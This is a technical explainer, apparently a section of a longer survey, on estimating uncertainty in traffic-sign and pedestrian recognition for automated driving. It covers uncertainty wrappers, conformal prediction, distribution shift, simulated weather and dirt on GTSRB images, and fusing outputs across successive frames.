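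Independence of the images is a strong assumption. Groß and colleagues calibrated on stretches of ten consecutive images from 392 photographed approaches to signs, and they made 28 copies of each approach with different simulated conditions. The 200 images in a leaf could come from as few as 20 stretches. If the network always got all ten images in a stretch right or all ten wrong, the leaf would hold only 20 independent observations, and the limit for a leaf with no errors would be 29% instead of 3.4%. This is the extreme case, but Groß and colleagues found that errors within a series depend strongly on one another. Their wrapper still showed almost no overconfidence on test images with the same structure. A cautious developer could calibrate on one image per sign, but would then have far fewer images.

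### The scope check and the combined estimate

The limit in a leaf applies only inside the target application scope. The wrapper therefore also estimates the probability *r* that the vehicle is within this scope. It can check fixed boundaries, such as a permitted region on the map, or measure how similar the current data are to the development data. Fraunhofer IESE has developed a method for measuring this similarity, called SafeML. Developers record the statistical properties of the training data and set a threshold, and the vehicle compares the data it receives in operation with this baseline. The institute has tried SafeML on traffic sign recognition and person detection.

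Developers cannot collect representative images of everything outside the scope. Kläs and Sembach handle this with a worst-case assumption, namely that the network is never right there. The probability of a correct answer is then at least the probability of being in scope times the probability of being right in that leaf. With $u_{\text{leaf}}$ as the leaf's upper limit, the combined estimate is

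$$u = 1 - r\,(1 - u_{\text{leaf}})$$

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrate this with a network that reports a speed limit of 50 and a wrapper that gives an upper bound on the probability of error at a confidence level of, for example, 99.99%. With German coordinates and no rain, the bound is below 0.2%. Rain of 7 millimetres an hour raises it to 1.7%. With coordinates in New York, which is outside the scope, the bound is 100%. If the position were uncertain and *r* were 0.95, the bound in the rainy case would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.983 = 0.066, or 6.6%, mostly because of the doubt about the position.

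The scope check is the only part of the wrapper designed to react to conditions missing from the calibration data, but it has been tested less than the decision tree. Groß and colleagues left it out because all their images were in scope, and the study of blood cells also omitted it. Checking whether a position falls within a boundary is simple, but a faded sign on a permitted road passes that check. A statistical comparison could in principle detect an unfamiliar kind of image, but it needs enough images to compare, and a particular damaged sign stays in a car's view for only a few seconds.

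### Jumps at the boundaries between leaves

Decision trees have hard boundaries, so a tiny change in one factor can move an image to a leaf with a very different limit. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, by Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, illustrates the problem with a simplified tree for pedestrian detection. A pedestrian just under 15.5 metres away gets an estimated probability of error of 0.21. Just beyond that distance, the estimate is 0.39 or 0.74, depending on how much of the pedestrian is visible. A car at 50 km/h covers nearly half a metre between frames at 30 frames a second, so the estimate can change this much from one frame to the next, and noise in the distance measurement could make it switch back and forth.

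The limits are still valid, since each one applies to the average image in its leaf. But the estimate doubles at 15.5 metres, while the actual difficulty of detecting a pedestrian changes gradually with distance. Each leaf averages over a range of distances, so its estimate is too high at the near end and too low at the far end.

The study compares several ways to soften the boundaries. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and averages their estimates. Because the trees split at slightly different distances, the average changes in smaller steps. A fuzzy tree sends an image down several branches at once with different weights. In one example, a pedestrian at 8.76 metres belongs half to a "near" branch and half to a "middle" branch. The image reaches three leaves with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and error probabilities of 0.38, 0.08 and 0.24, so the estimate is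 0.19 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.27. A soft tree works similarly but calculates the weights with an S-shaped curve. Gerber and colleagues also tested averages of many fuzzy trees and of many soft trees.

They generated street scenes in the driving simulator CARLA and ran a widely used detector, YOLOv3, on them. They counted an output as correct if its box overlapped enough with the pedestrian's true box. They calibrated all the methods at 99.99% confidence on about 402,000 data points and evaluated them on another 401,000.

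| Method | Brier score | Reported unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.0007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.123 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Averaged soft trees | 0.163 | 0.163 |

Only the random forest had a better Brier score than the plain tree, by about 2%. The soft trees' scores were a third worse. Gerber and colleagues consider the forest less attractive for many uses because its unreliability and overconfidence are much higher.

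The unreliability column probably exaggerates the difference. A plain tree gives the same estimate to thousands of images, so the estimate can be compared with their observed error rate. A soft tree gives almost every image its own estimate. When each group contains one image, its observed error rate is either 0 or 1, the resolution equals the variance, and the decomposition counts the entire Brier score as unreliability. The soft trees' figures match this pattern almost exactly. Sorting similar estimates into bins would have allowed a fairer comparison. The Brier score itself does not depend on the grouping, so the grouping does not explain the soft trees' poor Brier scores.

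Softening also weakens the guarantee. The binomial formula requires every calibration image to count in exactly one leaf, as it does in a plain tree. In a fuzzy tree, an image can count as half an image in each of two leaves, so the weighted number of errors no longer follows a binomial distribution. Averaging the limits from many trees is also not the same as calculating a limit for the average. Softening also increases computation, since a fuzzy tree of height 8 may need to combine up to 256 leaves for one image, whereas a plain tree follows a single path.

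### Split conformal prediction on a sign classifier

Conformal prediction leaves the network's scores unchanged and determines how low a class may score before one can safely exclude it. The common "split" version uses *n* labelled calibration images held out from training. For each image, the developer calculates a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the network did on the correct class, for instance as 1 minus that class's softmax score. A nonconformity score near 0 means the network strongly favoured the correct class.

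The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, and chooses a tolerated error rate ε. The threshold is

$$\hat q = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image *x*, the set contains every class *y* whose score is not worse than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

Suppose there are 19 calibration images with these sorted scores: 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.30, 0.38, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.91. For ε = 0.1, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th score is 0.62, so the set includes every class with a softmax score of at least 0.38.

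| New image | "20" | "30" | "70" | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | {20} |
| Tape across the number | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.45 | {20, 70} |
| Dense fog | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | empty |

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the 19 others, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore lands in the first 18 places with a probability of at least 18/20 = 0.9, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct class. The guarantee holds even if the softmax scores are poorly calibrated or the network is poor, but a poor network raises the threshold and makes the sets large. An empty set is valid and counts towards the 10% of failures, but a vehicle should treat it as having no usable answer.

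Smaller error rates need more calibration images. For ε = 0.001, *k* is at most *n* only if there are at least 999 of them. With fewer, only the full list of classes satisfies the guarantee.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 independent images, about 8% of calibration sets give a threshold that covers less than 80% of new images. With 999 images, coverage almost always lies between 87% and 93%. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), a study of robot navigation, therefore calibrates to a stricter error rate than its target, so that the target holds with 99% probability over the choice of calibration set. The wrapper's 99.9% confidence level has the same function.

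### Sets of answers, single probabilities and averages

Coverage of 90% is an average over all sets, so the probability that a particular set contains the right class may be higher or lower. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 signs receive a set with one class, and 800 of those sets are right. Another 120 signs receive a set with two classes, which includes the right one in 100 cases. The remaining 30 signs receive empty sets. Overall coverage is 90%, but the one-class sets are right 94% of the time and the two-class sets contain the right class 83% of the time. The set therefore does not give a vehicle the probability that a reading of "20" is wrong.

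The prediction set shows which classes the network may have confused, whereas a wrapper reports one probability for all confusions. With the set {20, 70}, a car can assume the lower limit. On average, the true limit is lower than the assumed one for at most 10% of signs, whether signs with empty sets are excluded or the car assumes the lowest possible limit for them.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*. They found the wrapper more reliable for estimating the probability that a single answer is correct, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For prediction sets, a combination of both methods adapted best to individual situations.

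Average coverage can also hide poor coverage in dangerous conditions. Suppose 90% of a developer's calibration images are clear and 10% are foggy, and the sets contain the right class for 93% of clear images and 63% of foggy ones. Average coverage is 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.90, so a 90% guarantee holds even though the sets miss the right class for 37% of foggy images. Ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage within a particular condition, which statisticians call conditional coverage.

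A wrapper can do better here if fog is one of its quality factors, because the tree can give fog its own leaf. But every input in a leaf gets the same error estimate, even if some are much riskier than others. For example, suppose 2% of the signs in a leaf for dry daylight are faded, and the network misreads 40% of the faded signs and 0.2% of the others. The average error rate is about 1%, so even a perfect estimate for the leaf would give a faded sign a 1% probability of error instead of 40%. A larger calibration set would not remove this discrepancy unless the wrapper could measure fading.

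For object detection, researchers use an extension called conformal risk control. It limits the average of a loss, such as the share of objects that a detector misses in an image, instead of the chance that a set leaves out the right class. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use it to choose the confidence threshold τ below which the software discards a box. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average share of missed objects in *n* calibration images, the rule selects the highest threshold for which

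$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most α. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.2, the average share missed in those images may be no higher than 0.192, so the correction for a limited sample is small. The guarantee requires that the share of missed objects not rise as the threshold falls, and that the lowest threshold meet the limit. The second condition can fail in practice, because lowering the threshold cannot recover any pedestrian for whom the network produces no box.

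### How a distribution shift breaks the guarantees

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. The wrapper requires the slightly stronger condition that the images within each leaf are independent draws from the same distribution.

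In the fog example, suppose the share of foggy images rises from 10% to 50% in November, while clear and foggy images look the same as before. Coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.78, although the developer promised 0.90. A wrapper with a separate leaf for fog would handle this change, because the additional foggy images would reach the fog leaf, where the limit is still correct.

If the fog is denser than any in the calibration set, the wrapper still sends the images to the fog leaf, but the network's error rate there exceeds the limit. The same failure occurs in the leaf for good conditions if faded signs are more common than they were during calibration. A wrapper's guarantee therefore holds when the frequency of each leaf changes, but not when the images within a leaf change. The guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction does not hold under either kind of change.

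The loss of coverage has a mathematical limit. The total variation distance between the calibration distribution *P* and the new distribution *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event *A*:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A\,\lvert P(A) - Q(A)\rvert$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Once the threshold is fixed, "the set contains the right class" is one such event, so its probability cannot fall by more than this distance. If the calibration images are independent draws from *P* and the new image is an independent draw from *Q*, it follows that

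$$\Pr\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon - d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

The guarantee for conformal risk control loosens in the same way. Taylor and colleagues give a general form in which the excess is proportional to the highest possible loss and to the summed distances between calibration and test distributions. The argument also applies within a wrapper's leaf, where the true error rate can exceed the limit by at most the distance between the distributions of old and new images in that leaf.

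In the November example the distance is 0.4, since the probability of fog rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The guaranteed coverage is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, well below the actual 0.78. The bound may be useless for a new camera. If the camera leaves a faint noise pattern in every image, and that pattern never occurred in the calibration images, it separates old images from new ones perfectly and the distance is 1. The guaranteed coverage is then below zero, even if the classifier ignores the pattern and works as well as before.

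A developer could apply the bound to the nonconformity scores instead of the images, since coverage depends only on the scores. The score distributions are usually closer together than the image distributions and much easier to measure. However, calculating the scores requires labelled images from the new conditions, and with enough of these the developer could recalibrate instead.

### Reweighting, calibration by group and their price

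Reweighting the calibration images can restore the guarantee if the developer knows how the conditions have changed. The developer weights each image by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. If 100 of 1,000 calibration images are foggy, but half the images on the new road will be, each foggy image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each clear image gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The developer then takes the weighted quantile of the scores.

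Weighting reduces the effective sample size. A common measure divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, which gives about 360 in this example instead of 1,000. If the calibration set contains no dense fog, weighting cannot make up for its absence. The weights are also rarely known as exactly as they are here. They are difficult to estimate for raw camera images, and errors in them bring back the loss of coverage that weighting was meant to prevent. Taylor and colleagues discuss a method that gives less weight to calibration data believed to be far from the current situation. They point out that the remaining distance in the method's bound is unknown in practice, so choosing the weights is a matter of judgement.

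Calibrating separately for each group gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how often each group occurs. The developer calculates one threshold for clear images and another for fog, and the guarantee holds in each condition. This method requires enough labelled images of every condition, and the vehicle must recognise the condition while driving. Fog denser than in the calibration images is still a shift within the fog group, as it would be within a wrapper's leaf.

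The prediction sets also have to grow where the network performs poorly. In detection, conformal risk control can keep missed objects within the chosen limit but cause so many false alarms that the detector is useless. When Taylor and colleagues calibrated separately for each condition, with a limit of 20% missed objects, they needed thresholds so low that the detector produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on the condition.

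### When acting on an estimate changes the next image

Distribution shift can occur even if the weather, the camera and the objects stay the same, because an uncertainty estimate can change the car's path and therefore which images come next. Suppose a car receives a high uncertainty estimate for a pedestrian behind a parked van. It slows down and moves to the left, and the camera now captures the pedestrian from a position that human drivers rarely took when they recorded the calibration images. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift.

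Recalibrating on images from the new path may not solve the problem, because new thresholds lead to different decisions and so to another path. Dixit and colleagues avoid this by calibrating for the worst position in each environment instead of an average over the positions that a particular robot visited.

The four-legged robot walks through rooms with chairs, using a depth sensor and a pretrained detector that puts boxes around obstacles. Each calibration room's nonconformity score is the smallest enlargement of the boxes that fully encloses all the chairs as seen from every position. Split conformal prediction then sets a threshold from the sorted scores, and the robot enlarges every box by that amount. Because the calibration examples are rooms rather than single images, the guarantee no longer depends on the route through a room. It carries over to any planner that reliably avoids the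 enlarged boxes.

Dixit and colleagues tested this worst-case version in 100 new simulated rooms against a version that averages errors over positions. The averaged version exceeded the permitted rate of missed obstacles at every level they tried, while the worst-case version stayed within it. It increased safety by up to 40% over the alternatives and only modestly reduced the share of completed tasks.

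Large boxes can block a path that is free. The robot reduces this problem by combining successive views and treating a place as occupied only if every view has marked it as occupied. This works for chairs because they don't move. On a road, a space that was free a second ago may now contain a child, so a car could not combine old and new views this way. "Every position" is an approximation even indoors, because Dixit and colleagues use a fixed sample of positions. A street also contains people who react to what the car does.

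A wrapper can handle part of the problem if it uses distance and viewing angle as quality factors. Slower driving would then change how many images fall into each leaf, without making the limits wrong. Groß and colleagues addressed a related risk in their calibration data by choosing a random starting point in each approach to a sign, so that the distances would not bias the estimates. But neither these factors nor worst-case calibration protects against a new kind of environment. The guarantee by Dixit and colleagues assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. A change in that distribution can invalidate the guarantee, however carefully the robot chooses its route.

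## Controlled experiments on traffic signs with simulated weather and dirt

Wrappers and conformal prediction need calibration images that represent real driving, and a wrapper also needs a record of the conditions in each image. Ordinary recordings rarely meet these needs. Researchers cannot produce fog on demand or put equal amounts of mud on many signs, and *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) points out that recorded traffic alone therefore does not allow controlled experiments. Many studies use software to add weather and dirt to ordinary photographs of signs. The correct class of each sign stays the same, and the researchers know exactly what they added.

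### The German benchmark

Many of these experiments use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp and colleagues published in 2011. It contains 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 classes. Each image shows one sign cropped from a larger frame, and the smallest images are about 25 pixels wide. The training images form 1,307 series of 29 or 30 images, each showing one physical sign growing larger as a car approaches it. The test images do not come in series.

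Networks make few errors on the original GTSRB images. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) reached 99.0% accuracy with an existing network pretrained on ImageNet. However, as Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) point out in *CURE-TSR*, all the images come from daytime drives, and the benchmark has no data on the type or severity of difficult conditions. A network with high accuracy on GTSRB may therefore still fail when the lens is steamed up.

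### How the software adds rain and dirt

*Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* (Jöckel and Kläs, 2019) describes a framework for adding such defects to images. Before changing an image, the software samples a time and a place on a German road, using street data from OpenStreetMap, and then samples matching weather from the records of the German weather service. This setting determines which defects occur together and how strong they are. For example, wind and the car's speed make the rain slant, and a sign in a forest collects greener dirt than one in a city. In their wrapper experiment, Groß and colleagues used calibration and test images based on a pool of 2.7 million such settings.

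The changes to the image itself are simple. Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, in *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software* (2019), give each defect a colour layer and an opacity layer. For each pixel with original brightness *x*, defect brightness *c* and opacity *a* between 0 and 1, the new brightness is

$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,c$$

The software draws rain as streaks that vary in length, direction and opacity, and generates lens dirt from a random pattern with natural-looking irregularities. Every image gets its own streaks and stains, which prevents the network from learning a fixed pattern. If half-opaque dirt with a brightness of 60 covers a white pixel with a brightness of 240, the resulting brightness is 0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 60 = 150. To simulate motion blur, the software blends the image with a shrunken copy of itself, which resembles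 the zoom effect of driving toward a sign.

The software also has to simulate how defects interact. Steam on a lens, for example, looks pale by day and dark at night. Signs have a reflective coating that makes them stand out in headlights, so the software keeps a map of the reflecting pixels and adjusts it where dirt covers the sign. It applies defects in the order light would reach them, from the sign to the surroundings to the camera.

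Groß and colleagues simulated nine defects: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, steam on the lens and motion blur. The settings stayed the same throughout each series of images, except for motion blur and artificial backlight, which could change. This matters for their results because a dirty sign stays dirty throughout the car's approach.

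### Testing one defect at a time

Most earlier tests applied a single defect to each image. Temel and colleagues added 12 types of defect, each at five levels of severity, to real video from Belgium and cropped out signs of 14 types. This gave them 3,334 test images for each defect type and level, or 200,040 in total. They trained seven simple classifiers, including a small convolutional network, on 7,292 images without added defects.

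Errors in the video encoding, which can shift parts of the picture, reduced accuracy the most. Even at the lowest level, they reduced the accuracy of every classifier by at least 30%. Severe blur and overexposure reduced accuracy by at least 27%. Darkness reduced it by a few percent at most because the classifiers normalised the brightness of each image first. Increasing the lens dirt by one level did not always cause more errors, since the new stains often missed the sign. The severity of a defect in the whole frame can therefore be a poor guide to the risk for one object in it, and a wrapper that measures only total lens dirt would have the same problem.

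Temel and colleagues also tried to make the classifiers more robust. Adding corrupted copies of existing training images reduced average accuracy by 0.45%. Adding images from a driving simulator raised accuracy in 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and defect. These images included no haze, but accuracy in haze still rose by 2.22% on average. Temel and colleagues attribute this to how their software simulates haze, by combining smoothing with changes of exposure, brightness and contrast. The blurred and overexposed training images already contained similar effects. Leaving one simulated defect out of the training data may therefore be a weak test of how well a network performs in unfamiliar conditions.

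Berghoff and colleagues tested larger networks and searched for the worst case. Their robustness score is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under every transformation they tried within a given range. A score of 86.5% for rotations up to 15 degrees means that for 13.5% of those images they found at least one rotation that made the network fail. Both networks scored at least 93.9% for noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. They were much less robust when some parts of the image could get brighter while others got darker, as happens with real reflections, and they did very badly when a single sticker could appear anywhere on the sign.

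The more accurate network was sometimes less robust. When every pixel could change by a small amount, the network with 97.4% accuracy still classified about half the images correctly, while the one with 99.0% accuracy classified almost none correctly.

Berghoff and colleagues also tested defects in pairs. The score was 94.7% for shifting the sign within the image, 93.0% for rescaling it and 85.5% for doing both. If 5.3% of images fail when shifted and 7.0% fail when rescaled, at least 87.7% withstand each change separately. At least 2.2% of the images therefore failed only when both changes were combined, so testing each defect separately would have missed them.

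These tests show under which conditions a classifier fails, but not its error rate on the road. CURE-TSR contains equal numbers of images at every level, and the robustness score counts the worst case, however rare. An uncertainty estimate must reflect how often each condition really occurs, which is why the conditions are drawn from weather records.

### Combining outputs from successive frames

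A car normally photographs a sign many times as it approaches. Groß and colleagues tested whether combining the outputs for these images (information fusion) reduces errors, and whether a wrapper can estimate the errors that remain. They randomly split the 1,307 series into 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. They used 28 copies of each calibration and test series, each with different settings and cut to ten consecutive images.

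The system combines the network's outputs by majority vote. After each frame, it reports the class the network has predicted most often so far, breaking ties in favor of the tied class predicted most recently. Voting therefore has no effect on the first two frames. Over all ten frames, the error rate was 7.89% for single outputs and 5.57% for fused outputs. At the tenth frame, the fused error rate was 3.69%. Part of this last improvement comes from the sign appearing larger in the image, which also helps single outputs, so the two averages are a better measure of the benefit of voting.

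The vehicle then needs the probability that the fused output is wrong. Groß and colleagues compared several rules for calculating it from the wrapper's estimates for the individual frames, which might be 0.05, 0.04 and 0.10 for three frames.

The naive rule multiplies the frames' estimates, which gives 0.0002 but assumes that the frames fail independently. The opportune rule takes the lowest estimate, 0.04, which is safe only if no estimate is too low. A few usually are, and taking the minimum tends to select them. The worst-case rule takes the highest estimate, 0.10, which is cautious but loses most of the benefit of having several frames.

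Groß and colleagues proposed a different method, a wrapper whose decision tree uses the history of the series as well as the image defects. They added four factors:

- the share of outputs so far that agree with the fused output
- the number of frames so far
- the number of different classes the network has output
- the cumulative certainty, which adds up 1 − *u* for every frame that agrees with the fused output

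For example, the network reads a sign as "70", "20", "20" and "20" in four frames, with estimated error probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05. The fused output is "20". The share of frames that agree with this output is 3/4, there are four frames and two classes, and the cumulative certainty of the agreeing frames is 0.85 + 0.92 + 0.95 = 2.72. The tree groups past cases by these numbers, and the wrapper counts how often the fused output was wrong in each group. This calculation requires no assumption about how errors in different frames are related.

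The results follow. Resolution is the variance minus a quantity that Groß and colleagues report as "unspecificity".

| Outputs and estimate | Brier score | Resolution | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.0075 | 0.0009 | 0.000007 |
| Fused outputs, ordinary wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.0039 | 0.0011 | 0.000039 |
| Fused outputs, naive rule | 0.0490 | 0.0092 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
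| Fused outputs, worst-case rule | 0.0588 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Fused outputs, opportune rule | 0.0481 | 0.0060 | 0.0015 | 0.00018 |
| Fused outputs, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0180 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The fall in the Brier score from 0.0661 to 0.0356 overstates the improvement in the estimates. About two thirds of the fall comes from lower variance, because fused outputs are wrong less often. The ordinary wrapper scored 0.0498 on the same fused outputs, which is a fairer baseline. The new factors cut that score by 29%, almost entirely through better resolution. The naive rule scored slightly better than the ordinary wrapper, even though its overconfidence was more than a hundred times as high.

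The time-series wrapper's lowest upper limit on the probability of error was 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence, and it applied to 65.9% of cases. The ordinary wrapper's lowest limit was more than twice as high and applied to little more than half as many cases. If the time-series wrapper's limit holds, the cases it covers contribute at most 0.47 percentage points to the overall error rate of 5.57%. The other cases must then have an average error rate of about 15% or more, so a car could slow down or wait for another frame in those.

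Most of the gain came from the share of agreeing outputs, which alone reduced the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370. The number of different classes alone reduced it to 0.0431 and the cumulative certainty alone to 0.0457, while the number of frames alone did not reduce it. The agreeing share and the cumulative certainty together achieved the full improvement.

Agreement between frames is good evidence when errors come and go, as they might with blur, but a "20" sign taped to look like a "70" can mislead the network in all ten frames, just as it can mislead every member of an ensemble. Unless one of the image factors reflects the tape, such a sign would probably fall in or near the group with the lowest error estimate. That group's limit of 0.72% comes from signs without tape, so it would not apply. The method also relies on tracking, because if the tracker mistakes two neighbouring signs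 for one, votes for the first will count toward the second.

### Why ten frames are not ten independent readings

The size of the improvement shows how strongly errors in successive frames depend on one another. If each frame had a 7.89% chance of error, independently of the rest, a vote over ten frames could fail only if at least five were wrong:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.0789^{k}\,0.9211^{10-k} \approx 0.00055$$

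This is about 0.05%, even if every tie is counted as an error and all the wrong predictions are of the same class. The figure would be even lower if the error rate varied from frame to frame but had the same average. The actual rate at the tenth frame was 3.69%, nearly 70 times higher.

A simple example reproduces this. Suppose that in 3.7% of approaches the sign is so dirty that the network misreads 90% of the frames, always as the same wrong class. In all other approaches it misreads 4.7% of the frames. The average error rate is 0.037 × 0.90 + 0.963 × 0.047 = 0.079. Voting removes nearly all the scattered errors in the other approaches but almost none in those with a very dirty sign, where the wrong class wins the vote. The error rate after ten frames is therefore about 3.7%. Groß and colleagues likewise explain, more generally, that conditions that stay constant or change slowly lead to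 systematic errors.

The naive rule is off by much more. For ten frames with an estimate of 0.0789 each, the product is about 1 in 100 billion. This is the probability that all ten outputs are wrong if they are independent, but a majority vote can fail with only five errors. The rule would therefore be too optimistic for majority voting even if the frames were independent.

Voting among several networks has a similar limit. Meding (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, cites Hansen and Salamon's proof that an ensemble approaches perfect accuracy as it grows, provided each member is right more than half the time and the members err independently. Members that process the same muddy image do not err independently, just as errors across successive frames of a muddy sign are not independent.

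### Whether 28 copies weaken the stated confidence

The 109,760 images in the calibration set came from only 392 photographed approaches, each with 10 images copied under 28 combinations of rain, light and dirt. The copies add information about the effects of these conditions, but not about how signs differ from one another. If a sign is difficult for the network because of its angle or background, it can be difficult in all 28 copies. A leaf of the tree needs 200 images, so the 280 from a single approach could be enough to fill it.

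Because the binomial limit assumes independent images, statisticians often correct for such clusters by using an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of images, *m* is the number per approach and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same approach. Suppose the leaf with the 0.72% limit holds 65.9% of the calibration images, the same share as in the test. That is about 72,000 images, or 185 per approach, and the observed error rate behind the limit would be about 0.62%.

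Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the effective sample to about 7,100 images. The limit at 99.9% confidence would then be just under 1%, and the confidence in the stated 0.72% would be roughly 80%. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit would be about 2%. These correlations are illustrative assumptions, but the true value is unlikely to be zero because the frames depend strongly on one another. The copies therefore lower the confidence in the stated limit below 99.9%, by an amount that depends on the correlation.

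The test showed no overconfidence, which is somewhat reassuring, but a single trial cannot distinguish 99.9% confidence from 90%. Developers could estimate the effect by repeatedly drawing whole approaches at random from the calibration set and recalculating the limits each time. Photographs of more signs would help, unlike more copies, because the 392 approaches average only about nine for each of the 43 classes.

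### Wrappers compared with other estimators

A deep ensemble processes the pixels, so it can give different uncertainty estimates for two signs in the same weather, whereas a wrapper gives the same estimate for every sign in a leaf. In 2021, Jöckel and Kläs asked whether a component outside the network could still do all of the uncertainty estimation.

Jöckel and colleagues' 2023 comparison of wrappers and conformal prediction included a baseline that estimates uncertainty inside the network, as deep ensembles do. The wrapper's estimates for single outputs were more reliable than the baseline's. Disagreement among an ensemble's members might still be useful as one of the wrapper's factors, because this result does not establish that the wrapper was better at distinguishing risky images from safe ones.

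Their combination of a wrapper with conformal prediction also kept coverage steadiest across conditions, which ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee. All four researchers work at the institute that developed the wrapper, so a comparison by another group would carry more weight.

### Recent studies with GTSRB

In *Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks*, Ditzel, Jaziri and colleagues (2025) estimated the uncertainty of each pixel before it reached the network. One of their two inputs was relative colour, for instance the red value divided by the sum of red, green and blue. This ratio hardly changes in shadow, but it is noisy in dark pixels. If all three values halve while the camera noise stays the same, the variance of the ratio quadruples. The other input described the texture around each pixel by recording which neighbours are brighter than it. They calculated the probability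 that a pixel really has a colour, or differs from its neighbours, given the noise. The first layers of the network gave uncertain pixels less weight.

| Input | Accuracy without pixel confidence | Accuracy with pixel confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 98.62% | – |
| Relative colour | 90.14% | 69.0% |
| Texture | 98.0% | 94.92% |

The weighting lowered accuracy for both inputs. Ditzel and colleagues attribute the drop for colour to the many signs that share the same colours and differ in other features. The digits on a speed limit sign are black on white, so a measure of colour confidence suppresses the pixels that separate "20" from "70". When they merged the 43 classes into seven groups by colour and shape, accuracy with colour confidence rose to 97.92%. Uncertainty about a pixel's colour differs from uncertainty about the sign's class, and reducing the influence of pixels with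 uncertain colour can increase classification errors.

A network that combined texture with confidence-weighted colour reached 98.12%, close to the ordinary network, and outperformed it when training used at most 5, 10, 50 or 100 images per class. The method could therefore help with rare signs, but Ditzel and colleagues did not test whether its final confidence scores match the observed error rates.

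Gao and colleagues combined three networks with different architectures, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. Their preferred rule is a weighted sum of the networks' softmax scores, with higher weights for networks whose typical errors are less dangerous. Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the networks score a sign 0.05, 0.70 and 0.60 for "20" and 0.95, 0.25 and 0.35 for "70". A plain average favours "70" by 0.52 to 0.45 because the first network is very confident, whereas the weighted sum favours "20" by 0.53 to 0.43.

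They tested the system on adversarial images, in which an attacker uses the network's gradients to calculate tiny pixel changes that cause errors. Single networks lost much of their accuracy, and the weighted combination lost less. This result is weak evidence of how the combination would perform in bad weather, because an attack tailored to one network may not fool another, whereas dense fog removes the same information from the input of all three.

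Newer datasets address the small number of signs. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces TS-1M, a large global collection, with a benchmark and a field experiment. It cautions that high benchmark accuracy may not carry over to real driving and that many kinds of sign are too rare for existing methods to recognise reliably. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) provides synthetic images of German signs and argues that simulation can supply rare or dangerous scenes that are hard to record. More signs would help with the clusters in the calibration data, but synthetic signs would help only if networks fail on them as often as on real ones.

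### What simulation controls and what it leaves out

Simulation lets researchers compare the same sign with and without dirt, so any new error must come from the dirt. They can also produce as many images of rare combinations of conditions as they need and set how often each combination occurs. Fraunhofer IESE explains in an article on reproducing its sign images with generative AI that classical image processing gives developers full control. The generative method takes less effort to design, but its results are harder to predict.

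The framework by Jöckel and Kläs can imitate inaccurate sensors, for example by adding a typical error to the GPS position, but no standard sensor measures dirt on a sign. The software records exactly how much dirt it adds to each sign, whereas a vehicle has to estimate the amount from the image, probably with another neural network that can also be wrong.

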